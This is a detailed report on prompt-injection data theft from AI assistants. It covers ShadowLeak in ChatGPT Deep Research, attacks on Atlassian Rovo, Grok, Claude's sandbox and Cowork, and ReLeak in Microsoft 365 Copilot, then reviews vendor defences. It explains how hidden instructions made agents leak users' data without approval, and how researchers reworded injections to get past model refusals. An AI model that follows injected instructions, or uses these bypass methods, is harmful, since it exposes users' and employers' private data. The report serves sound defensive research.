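Images and clicked links make Maria's browser send the request through her employer's network. When an assistant in the cloud opens a page, the provider's machines send the request straight to the attacker's server, so neither her browser's content security policy nor her employer's firewall applies. Maria's computer communicates only with the provider, so her employer sees an encrypted connection to an approved service. Even if her employer decrypts the traffic, it might find only her question and a normal answer.

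The link previews that Slack's servers fetch also bypass the employer's network, but they start with a message that people can read, whereas a tool call may leave nothing in the chat.

This applies to assistants that run on the provider's machines. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually sends its requests through the developer's own network, where a firewall can still stop them.

### ShadowLeak

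*ShadowLeak*, an advisory that the security company Radware published on 18 September 2025, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources on a topic and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web, and the attack required access to both.

The attacker sent the victim an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. It contained instructions hidden from human readers, for example in tiny or white-on-white text. The instructions directed the agent to find an employee's full name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, then look the employee up on a web page on the attacker's server, with those details in the page's URL.

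In Radware's example, the victim asked for deep research on that day's emails about a new employee process. The agent read a genuine HR email with the name and address, along with the attacker's email, and opened the page. It didn't ask for confirmation, and nothing about the web request appeared in the chat.

Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but expects it to work with any source that users can connect to Deep Research, such as Google Drive, Outlook, Teams or GitHub, and to expose contracts and customer records. The prediction is reasonable, since an attacker can put text in a shared file or a meeting invitation as easily as in an email.

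#### How reliable it was

Radware found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get the agent to open a suspicious address. The agent blocked the first versions of the attack. In some attempts it searched the web for the address instead of opening it. Later versions sometimes got the agent to open the page, but often without the personal details. Radware eventually disguised the request and the data well enough to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

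The company's longer technical account, also called *ShadowLeak*, reports a 100 percent success rate "in repeated tests" for the final version of the email. The advisory reports that a simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time, and that refinements raised the rate considerably. These figures probably describe different versions of the email, although the advisory's simple version sounds similar to the ones that the agent blocked in the technical account.

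Radware doesn't give the number of tests in either account. If it ran ten, an attack with a true success rate of 74 percent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the attack usually works than for the claim that it always does.

#### The fix

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes researchers' reports to companies, and added a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI neutralised the attack.

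Radware doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. OpenAI may have restricted the addresses the agent could open or trained the agent to recognise malicious emails. Restricting addresses would be a stronger fix, because it would also apply to emails the agent failed to recognise. During its tests, Radware noticed that ChatGPT limited images to a set of trusted domains, but it saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent opened. Such a limit is harder to impose on a research tool, which is useful largely because it can read pages nobody approved in advance.

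A company that let ChatGPT read Gmail or browse the web, but not both, was safe from this attack. Radware, which sells a product for protecting AI agents, overstates the problem in its advisory. It calls the flaw "impossible to prevent" because the victim doesn't have to click anything.

### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can search Jira, where teams track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets and uploaded a guide to managing a backlog of work. The guide contained hidden instructions. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence as the user had asked, but it also added what it found to a web address on the attacker's site and opened that address.

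The attacker's log then contained the tickets and the text of the Confluence documents. Rovo didn't ask for approval. A user who reopened the chat later would see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the theft.

An attacker could take any data that Rovo could reach for that user, including data in connected services outside Atlassian. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Rovo is still limited by each user's permissions, so the attack did not automatically expose all of a company's data. How much a company could lose depended on what the person who uploaded the file could access.

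PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. Uploading a file is an ordinary way to use an assistant, so the label is defensible, but the attacker has to get the file to the user first. PromptArmor says the instructions could also come from a support ticket, which a stranger can often submit directly. An attack through a ticket would be much more like EchoLeak, but PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file.

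#### Why the web-search setting didn't stop it

Atlassian lets administrators turn off Rovo's web search for an entire organisation. PromptArmor did this and the attack still worked. The setting removed Rovo's ability to search the web, but not the tool it used to open search results. The attack did not need a search because the hidden instructions already supplied the attacker's address.

PromptArmor reported that the attack worked even with Rovo's web search turned off, and it is the only source for this claim. The Hacker News found that Atlassian's page about the setting didn't specify whether it covered addresses that Rovo wrote and opened itself, so an administrator could easily have assumed that turning off web search would keep Rovo off the web.

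By December 2026, Atlassian offered two separate settings, described in its *Manage web access for Rovo*. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. Both are on by default. Turning off Web access should remove the tool that PromptArmor used, if the setting works as described. Atlassian doesn't say on the page when it added the setting or whether it stops this attack. It warns that a connected tool may still work when web access is off, and such a tool could have its own way to send data out.

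#### Atlassian's response

Atlassian thanked PromptArmor for its report and gave it a case number. PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July 2026, heard nothing more, and published in August. The Hacker News could not confirm a later fix.

Atlassian did comment publicly on a related attack that Varonis presented on 7 August. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that, when a signed-in user clicked it, put the attacker's prompt into Rovo and ran it, much as in SearchLeak. The attack then used Rovo's built-in research agent, which could browse websites without further user input, to send out company data. Varonis demonstrated the theft of Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content.

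Atlassian took eight months to fix RovoBlast, which was reported on 4 November 2025 and fixed on 8 July 2026, according to loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*. After the fix, RovoBlast links no longer ran an attacker's prompt. PromptArmor's attack didn't use a link, and Rovo was still vulnerable to it when PromptArmor published. The July fix thus seems to have blocked one way of getting an attacker's prompt into Rovo without stopping Rovo from sending data out.

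In SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an Atlassian spokesperson said the company was working with customers on "protective controls" and investing in additional solutions. The spokesperson said the attack required a user to give Rovo untrusted content, and that this class of attack affects AI systems across the industry. Atlassian compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source.

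The part about untrusted content fits PromptArmor's uploaded file better than Varonis' link, so Atlassian may have had both reports in mind. Atlassian's advice is hard to follow in either case, because employees can't check hidden text and a company that runs a public help desk in Jira has to accept tickets from strangers.

### Grok

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a user who asked Grok to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions in a form that automated scanners couldn't read but Grok could recover. Grok followed them and opened a web address on the attacker's server, with the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts the user had typed in that conversation included in the address. Grok showed no warning and didn't ask for confirmation.

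The private data was the conversation itself, so the user didn't have to connect a mailbox or upload a file. In the demonstration, the conversation included information about the user's health. Adversa AI's title refers to "chat histories", but the attack as described took the user's side of the current conversation, and Adversa AI doesn't claim to have reached earlier ones.

Adversa AI acknowledges that Rehberger had been demonstrating versions of data theft through an assistant's own requests since 2023, using tools that let the assistant run code. Adversa AI added a new way to get the instructions past the scanners.

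Adversa AI also tested Gemini and found that hidden instructions could make it write material it would normally refuse to produce. Rony Utevsky, the lead researcher, said in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because code it runs can't contact outside websites. This may not be the full explanation, since Grok sent the data with its page-opening tool, not from the code it ran. But if Gemini has no tool that an attacker can use to send the data, the same instructions can do less harm.

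#### Whether xAI has fixed it

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or date for a fix. It didn't respond to further messages on 4 and 10 August, and the attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in the year, didn't respond to The Register either.

xAI had still not acted by 25 August, according to Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*. No public report of a fix seems to have appeared between then and early December. xAI could have changed Grok without announcing it, as OpenAI did after ShadowLeak, so the current status is uncertain.

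xAI had dismissed a similar problem before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an attack that Rehberger reported in 2024, in which Grok leaked chat messages along with the user's name and region. xAI closed the report and said the flaw had no practical impact, although three volunteers had reproduced the leak on the first try. The attacker also got the user's IP address, which suggests that the request came from the user's browser. In the 2026 attack, the attacker's server would presumably have recorded the address of one of xAI's machines instead.

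### Who can see the request and who can block it

The provider's software makes the request, so the provider can record the full address and refuse to open it. Users and employers have much less to go on:

| Attack | What the user could notice | What the employer could observe | Who could block the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Nothing in the chat | The incoming email, but not the request | OpenAI; the company only by disconnecting Gmail or turning off browsing |
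| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | Normal suggestions for the tickets | The uploaded file and whatever Rovo's logs contain | Atlassian; administrators by blocking Rovo and perhaps now by turning off Web access |
| Grok | No warning, but the address appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning | A connection to Grok | xAI |

A Grok user who read the displayed reasoning might have spotted the theft, but probably too late to stop it.

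An employer can try to stop the attack before the assistant reads the text. Radware suggests removing hidden text from emails before they reach the assistant, but considers this much less effective than monitoring what the agent does. Removing hidden text also doesn't stop an attacker from writing the instructions in plain view, since the victim may never open the email. With Grok, the employer can't filter the web page because Grok fetches it directly.

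Employers can't inspect the assistant's outgoing requests on their own networks. Radware points out that even a strict allowlist on a company's network would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the data left from OpenAI's servers. The absence of unusual activity in a company's network logs is therefore little evidence that its data is safe.

The provider's logs could fill this gap if customers can see them and they contain enough detail. Varonis advises companies to review Rovo's logs and set alerts for unusual activity, but warns that theft through the research agent can look like "normal research". Adversa AI recommends recording every tool call with the exact values the assistant sent. For Rovo, such a record would include the attacker's address and the text of the tickets, which would be missing from a log that showed only that Rovo had opened a web page.

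Administrators can also limit what Rovo can reach. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* explains how to block it for particular apps and, in a newer version of the controls, for particular groups of users, so a company could block it for its payroll staff. But blocking Rovo in one Jira app leaves shared features such as search and chat available if another Jira app on the same site still has Rovo enabled.

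Adversa AI recommends that an assistant ask the user for approval before it contacts a new site and show the complete address, including any data in it. When nobody is there to approve the request, the software should refuse it. A company that builds its own agent can add this check, but users of Grok or ChatGPT depend on the provider to do so.

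## Emails sent and files saved or shared by the assistant

Images, links and web requests carry private data inside a web address. An assistant that can send email or manage files can leak whole documents through functions that office workers use every day.

### What an email can carry

Suppose Maria's assistant can send email for her. The stranger's delivery notice now contains instructions to send the payroll spreadsheet to its sender. The model writes a tool call with a recipient, a subject, a short message and the name of the file. The mail software then attaches the file and sends the email.

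A model can leak a spreadsheet by email just by naming the file to attach, whereas leaking it through an image would require writing out the contents in the image's address. Many mail services accept attachments of about 25 megabytes, which is as much data as nearly 17,000 images could carry with 1,500 bytes in each address.

Email also leaves better evidence than a web request. Maria's sent folder normally shows the message, its recipient and the attachment. The message also passes through her company's mail system, which can log it and can scan or hold messages to outside addresses. An assistant that can delete mail could remove the sent copy, but probably not the mail system's log. The company would learn from these records what it had lost and to whom, though usually only after the stranger had the file.

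Sending an email is a single step with a named recipient, so software can easily hold the message until the user approves it, as Microsoft does in Outlook. The user needs to check the recipient and the attachment, because an attacker's instructions can specify a harmless-looking subject line.

Restricting recipients is harder. The company could let the assistant write only to colleagues, but an assistant that handles customers' mail has to answer strangers, and the sender of the delivery notice is a stranger who seems to expect a reply. Even a message to a colleague could leak data if it contained an image from an outside server, with the salaries in the image's web address, and the colleague's mail program loaded the image. Many mail programs would prevent this because they block outside images by default.

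Agents sometimes send email on a stranger's instructions. In OpenAI's 2025 test of its browser agent, an email containing a prompt injection made the agent send a resignation letter. The agent used the same function it would use to send a stolen document.

### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

Plugins gave ChatGPT some of its first ways to act on other services. In 2023 Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, warned that some of them could send data straight to an attacker, for example by emailing the chat history. Many plugins ran as soon as the model called them, without asking the user. OpenAI later banned this in its store policy but enforced the ban inconsistently. Zapier, whose service connects different apps, quickly fixed a similar bug. Rehberger thought OpenAI should fix the problem in ChatGPT itself, since users otherwise depended on the developer of every plugin they turned on.

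Other plugins created documents, diagrams or videos and stored them online. Such a plugin could put a whole conversation into a document, but the attacker would not know where to find it. In September 2023 Rehberger got around this by combining two channels:

1. The injected instructions made ChatGPT record the conversation using any suitable plugin that the user had turned on.
2. The plugin saved the result online and returned a link to it.
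3. ChatGPT displayed an image with that link in its address, so the link reached the attacker's server.
4. The attacker opened the link and read the conversation.

The image had to carry only the link, so the limit on the length of a web address hardly mattered. In one test, the link was 45 characters long and led to a diagram. In another, it led to a video with the conversation in its subtitles. A plugin that made QR codes instead put the text of the conversation in its link, so the image leaked the conversation directly and the length limit applied again.

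One wording of Rehberger's instructions triggered an extra confirmation prompt in ChatGPT, but a different wording did not. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of the findings on 23 September 2023 and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI's later restrictions on images should have stopped the third step, but the plugin could still have saved the conversation on another company's site, where only a hard-to-guess address protected it. An attacker who obtained that address in some other way, such as through a link the user clicked, could have read the conversation.

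### Sharing a file with an outsider

An assistant that manages files may also be able to change who can open them. The stranger's instructions could then make it share the payroll spreadsheet with an outside account, just as Maria might share it with the company's accountant. The stranger then signs in to the same storage service and opens the file. The file stays where it is and nothing contacts the stranger's server, so a content security policy (CSP) or an allowlist of web domains has nothing to block.

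Sharing a file can expose more than emailing a copy, which contains only the data at the time it was sent. If an assistant shares a salary spreadsheet with an outsider, that person may see every later change until someone removes their access.

Companies can usually forbid sharing with outsiders, though, everywhere or for particular folders. The storage service enforces this rule whatever the model writes, so it doesn't matter whether the model recognises the injection. The rule inconveniences staff who work with clients or suppliers. It also covers only files that stay in the company's storage, so an assistant that can copy a file and upload it elsewhere can get around it.

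### Claude's file interface

In September 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to create spreadsheets, documents and slides. Claude does this by running code in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's announcement ended with a warning that the feature gave Claude internet access, which "may put your data at risk" (Willison, 2025, *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*).

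By default, code in the sandbox could contact only a short list of domains. Most of them hosted software packages, and Anthropic called the setting "Package managers only". Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* points out that the first domain on the list was for Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude. A program that contacts the API supplies a key that identifies an account, and the sandbox let Claude's code use any account's key.

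Rehberger's attack, reported in October 2025, began when a user asked Claude to summarise a document with hidden instructions. Claude used its memory feature to look up the user's last conversation and saved it as a file in the sandbox. It then ran code that uploaded the file to Anthropic, using a key the attacker had included in the instructions. The file appeared in the Anthropic account of the attacker, who could download it or ask Claude about it.

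Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes, 20,000 times the 1,500 bytes of the image example, and the attacker could have Claude upload several files. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the attack worked only if Claude had network access, which was on by default in some plans.

The allowlist worked as designed, since the file went only to Anthropic. But Anthropic stores files for many customers, and the list did not distinguish between their accounts. Superhuman had the same problem with Google Forms, because Google was an approved company but collected data for whoever had made the form. Embrace The Red suspects that other domains on Claude's list would also have allowed exfiltration. This is likely, because the list included GitHub and similar sites, where anyone with an account can publish files.

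The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, apparently because they contained a visible key. Rehberger eventually made the instructions look harmless enough for Claude to follow. The post gives no success rate.

#### Anthropic's response

Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue. On 30 October it said that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that it had closed the report because of a mistake in its process.

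The classification mattered because it affected the choice of remedy. If the problem is the model's behaviour, the obvious remedy is to train Claude to refuse such instructions. Rehberger argued that the problem was a security flaw in the default network settings, and proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the signed-in user's account. An injection could still make Claude upload a file, but the file would go to the victim's own account. Rehberger has the better argument, since this fix would work even when Claude follows the injected instructions.

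Anthropic's documentation already described the risk and advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But an upload can finish in seconds, so even a watchful user may not stop it in time. Users could also turn off network access or approve specific domains, but someone who saw "Package managers only" had little reason to think the default was unsafe.

### Claude Cowork

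The same upload route was still open eleven weeks later, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that can read folders on a user's computer. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after the release. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces the flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but PromptArmor credits Rehberger with finding it in the ordinary Claude chat.

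In the demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file that posed as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for a type of task. The file contained further instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Cowork uploaded the largest file it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account. That file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

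Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that blocked almost all outside domains. Willison (2026) explained in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that this restriction was meant to protect users against this kind of theft, but that Anthropic's API was exempt. Cowork did not ask for approval before the upload, and users could see the full command only if they expanded the block that contained it in the chat.

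A skill is a good place for an attacker to put instructions because the user wants the assistant to follow it. An assistant can reasonably distrust instructions in a delivery notice, but it has to follow a skill for the skill to be of any use. The Decoder notes that people already share skill files online. The attack didn't depend on a skill, though, and PromptArmor says an ordinary document, a web page or a connected tool could also have supplied the instructions.

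PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, the company got the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records after a user supplied a malicious guide to setting up software. These results show that both models could fail, but not how often.

Anthropic had described Cowork as a research preview "with unique risks". It told users to watch for suspicious actions and to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files. Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, thought it unfair to ask non-programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection. The advice about files was also awkward, because Anthropic encouraged people to use Cowork to tidy their desktops, and few people know exactly what is in the folders they want tidied.

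After the report, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. This restriction would reduce what an injection could take, but an injection could still upload files to an attacker's account unless Anthropic also checked whose account received them. Cowork could also send data out through the user's browser or text-messaging tools, if the user has connected them.

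### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one of them, Copilot saved a file that leaked data after the conversation had ended. The same team found EchoLeak when it was called Aim Labs.

All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieved when an employee made an ordinary work request. The employee did not have to open the email. Colantuoni (2026) explains in *ReLeak: furto di dati tramite Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Copilot did not follow direct commands in the email, but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. All three got past Microsoft's protections against prompt injection.

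The attacks differed in how the data left, as the accounts by Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explain:

| Route | What contacted the attacker's server | Identifier | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in Copilot's answer | Bing's servers | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Link in a document that Copilot saved | Microsoft's background file processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
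| Code that Copilot ran | The code itself | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

#### The image route

Much like SearchLeak, Cato's attack sent data out through a Markdown image with Bing as the relay. SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, which Cato's attack replaced with an email.

Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. That fix had left the relay open, unless Cato used a different part of Bing. Microsoft patched the attack Cato reported exactly five months after Varonis made SearchLeak public.

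#### The document route

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's services for storing company files. Suppose Maria, whose company uses Copilot, asks it about the week's deliveries. Copilot retrieves the stranger's notice and follows its instructions to save a report containing a link to the stranger's server, with the staff salaries in the link's address. Maria reads the answer and closes the chat. A few minutes later, one of Microsoft's servers processes the new file and requests the link, which sends the salaries to the stranger.

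Antipov reports that in Cato's tests, this request came one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Storage services routinely process new files, for example to make thumbnails, build a search index or check for malware. It is unclear which of these jobs requested the link, but the effect was the same as with a link preview in Slack.

Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot's answers did little to block this route, because the link was in a file and neither the chat window nor the browser had to process it. To prevent such leaks, a vendor has to check everything the model writes, wherever it goes, or stop its background services from requesting outside addresses found in files.

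The delay also makes the theft harder to trace. Copilot's records might show that it saved a document, but the request came minutes later from a different Microsoft service, so an investigator would have to connect the two. The document might help, because it stays in storage with the stolen text in its link unless someone deletes it. Cato's attack needed only one link, but a document with more links could presumably have carried more data than a single address allows.

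#### The code route and the use of AI agents

The third attack is a borderline case of using a permitted channel, because the researchers broke through a network block on Copilot's code tool and had the code contact their server directly. Microsoft's documentation said the tool could not send data out.

Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help find the weaknesses. The agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. An attacker with similar agents can try many versions of an injection with little effort, which is a serious problem for defences that only make each one less likely to work. The code tool is also available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but according to Antipov, nobody has confirmed that the flaws affect those agents.

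#### The patches and Cato's verdict

Microsoft fixed the flaw in the code tool four to seven weeks after Cato reported it, depending on the exact date of the report. The other two flaws took roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to fix. All three fixes were faster than the one for EchoLeak, which took five months. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Antipov could confirm a public severity score only for the flaw in the code tool. The score was initially 7.4 out of 10 and was later raised to 8.6. When Faisal wrote on 5 December, two of the three identifiers were still marked as reserved, meaning their full public records had not yet appeared.

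Cato said it knew of no affected customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) attributes this statement to Cato, as does the body of Faisal's article, although the subheading of Faisal's article attributes it to Microsoft. The source matters because Microsoft ran the servers that passed on the data in the image and document attacks and could search their logs, while Cato would know of a theft only if someone told it.

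Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a reason to say this, but the evidence on injection supports it. More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a stranger's email could still get past Microsoft's detection and make Copilot put company data in a web address.

Microsoft's record on closing channels is more mixed. Cato's image attack went through Bing instead of the Teams service used in EchoLeak, so Microsoft may already have closed the Teams relay. Faisal attributes the new attacks to abilities Copilot had gained, such as displaying images, writing files and running code. This explanation fits the file and code attacks better than the image attack, since EchoLeak had already used an image. Microsoft could plausibly have overlooked a background job that opens links in saved files, but its failure to close the Bing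 relay is much harder to excuse, because Varonis had publicly described that relay weeks before Cato reported it again.

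## What vendors changed and what the changes cover

Vendors have mostly responded to these leaks by changing the software around the model. They stop displaying images, restrict domains, remove or rewrite links, check an address before loading it, or ask the user first. These changes are meant to keep data from getting out even if the model obeys an attacker. Some vendors also try to keep the attacker's text out of retrieval, so that the model never reads it.

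### Turning images off

Mistral's LeChat and Google's Gemini both block outside images, so the browser doesn't request them even if an injection gets the assistant to include one in its answer. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), software in Gemini finds external image URLs in an answer and doesn't load them. Users lose outside photos, maps and charts, but this matters little in an assistant that mostly answers in text, and the vendor can still show images it hosts.

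Browsers load other resources besides images without a click, so a fix has to cover those too. In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display small web pages inside the chat. The preview removed image tags, but a page's style sheet, which sets its colours and lettering, could still request a background picture or a font from another server. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a shared Word document that made Copilot find an email and put the email's contents in the address of a font. By default, Copilot showed the page's code and left the user to open the preview, but the injected instructions could make Copilot open it. Rehberger found the gaps by asking Copilot for as many ways as possible to load an outside resource.

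In July 2025, three months before Rehberger reported this, Microsoft wrote that it protects against variants of each reported flaw as well as the flaw itself. Loading an outside font is a close variant of loading an outside image, so Microsoft evidently hadn't applied that policy to the new preview.

A fix in one product may not reach the vendor's other products either. Anthropic had fixed the image flaw in Claude by September 2023 but did not fix a version of it in Claude's iPhone app until late 2024, according to a note by Rehberger reproduced in Willison (2025). Google made the same mistake with Antigravity, a programming tool it released in November 2025, five months after describing Gemini's protection. A researcher reported that Antigravity leaked data through Markdown images, and Google called this intended behaviour. Willison adds that Google's page for security researchers listed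 data exfiltration in Antigravity as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

### Restricting domains

An assistant that needs only a few sites loses little usefulness under an allowlist. A programming agent, for instance, mostly needs sites that host software packages. When OpenAI gave its cloud programming agent Codex internet access in June 2025, it left the access off by default and offered a ready-made list of 71 such domains. Users could also limit Codex to types of request that only fetch data. That limit would stop a file upload like the one Rehberger demonstrated against Claude, but not a leak through a web address, because a request to fetch a page can still carry data in its address.

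For a research assistant the cost is much higher, since its users want it to find pages that nobody has approved.

Several allowlists failed because of relays or expired domains, but some had simpler faults. The browser tool in Google's Antigravity could open only approved domains, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address and record the requests sent to it. PromptArmor used it to collect a developer's cloud credentials.

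Rehberger also found that the content security policy (CSP) for Microsoft's Copilots differed between sites, so Copilot had different protection in Excel Online than in SharePoint. The lists of allowed sources included test environments, and some entries contained what looked like employees' user names. The rule for fonts was looser than the rule for images and let the browser contact Rehberger's own server. A vendor that puts one assistant into many apps therefore has to maintain a separate list for each app or enforce the restriction in a component that all the apps share.

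### Removing or rewriting links

Some vendors apply an allowlist to links as well. After a researcher stole private code through the GitLab Duo assistant in 2025, GitLab added a check that limits links and images in Duo's answers to trusted domains. This prevents leaks that require a click as well as automatic ones, but it also blocks harmless links to other domains.

Google removes only links that it has already flagged as malicious, replacing them in Gemini's answer with "suspicious link removed". Other links still work, including new ones created by an attacker.

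Rewriting a link sends the user through another address before the original destination. The security company Tenable observed that Gemini sent links in its answers through an address on google.com, as Google Colab does to show a confirmation page. The rewritten link still contains the attacker's address and any private text in it, so a user who continues past the page leaks the data.

These changes don't cover requests that the assistant makes itself. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Gemini opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the user's saved details and location. Google's protections for images and Markdown didn't apply to the browsing tool, and Gemini didn't ask for confirmation. Google has since blocked the attack.

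### OpenAI's address checks

OpenAI took a different course from most vendors. It kept outside images and links, and tried to decide which individual addresses were safe.

#### From refusal to a first check

Rehberger reported ChatGPT's image flaw by email in early April 2023, when OpenAI had no bug bounty programme. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes "little traction or appetite to fix the problem", and an earlier post on the blog gives OpenAI's position as "won't fix". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* says Rehberger received no response, which is probably too strong because he mentions lengthy discussions with the company that April. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI closed a further report in November as "Not Applicable".

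The first check appeared in December 2023, the day after Rehberger used the flaw to take a consenting user's conversation in a live demonstration. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT web page sent an image's address to OpenAI's server for a safety check before displaying the image. If the address failed the check, the browser never contacted the attacker.

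OpenAI didn't publish its criteria, and they looked erratic from outside. Rehberger put 36 images on a server, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT displayed nine of them. It displayed the image for "a" but not the one for "d", although the addresses differed only in that letter. Rehberger used the images that worked to send "hi" to the server, one request per letter.

The check also ran only in the web version. Each ChatGPT app had to send its own request to the server, and the iPhone app didn't yet do so, which left it open to the original attack. Rehberger suggested checking addresses on OpenAI's server before sending the answer, which would have protected every app. OpenAI may have avoided this because it would slow down answers, which ChatGPT displays as the model writes them.

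Rehberger presented ways around the check at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. Tenable independently found a similar bypass and reported it to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable (2025) published its advisory.

#### From sites to exact addresses

OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, about when it fixed ShadowLeak. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes the ShadowLeak fix as an allowlist and explains how Radware bypassed it with a new attack, ZombieAgent. Radware's instructions gave the agent a prepared address for each letter and digit, and the agent opened them in the order that spelled out the data. In response, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless the address was in a well-known public index.

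OpenAI explained the reasoning in January 2026. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) rejects lists of trusted sites for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first domain can miss the real destination. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms. OpenAI therefore asks whether the exact address was already public:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
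2. When ChatGPT wants to load an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and waits for a decision.

If the stranger's notice tells Maria's assistant to open a tracking page with the staff salaries in the address, the assistant doesn't open it. The crawler may have found the tracking page, but it can't have found the address with the salaries added. The check works without recognising the injection or the salaries. It also restricts the assistant less than an allowlist of domains, because the assistant can still read any public page that the crawler has found.

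By March 2026 OpenAI had applied the check, which it calls Safe Url, to pages and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and pages in Deep Research. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that small applications built inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for consent. Rehberger believes Google uses its search index in a similar way but doubts that Microsoft's Copilots have such a check.

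One outside test is consistent with OpenAI's account but can't confirm it. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the underlying model, called directly rather than through ChatGPT, leaked in up to 100 percent of trials. The address check or some other safeguard might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't attribute it to either. With only 48 trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

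OpenAI deliberately limited the guarantee to private data in the address, and says the guarantee doesn't make the page trustworthy. Loading a public address reveals that somebody loaded it, which may be why Permiso could still get ChatGPT to request a tracking image in May 2026. Rehberger warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may release features without it.

For people who want a stricter limit, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode on personal accounts, including free ones, in 2026. OpenAI describes it, in a passage quoted by Willison, as a way to prevent "the final stage" of data exfiltration by limiting outbound requests. Users who turn it on have less access to the web.

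### Anthropic's rule for opening pages

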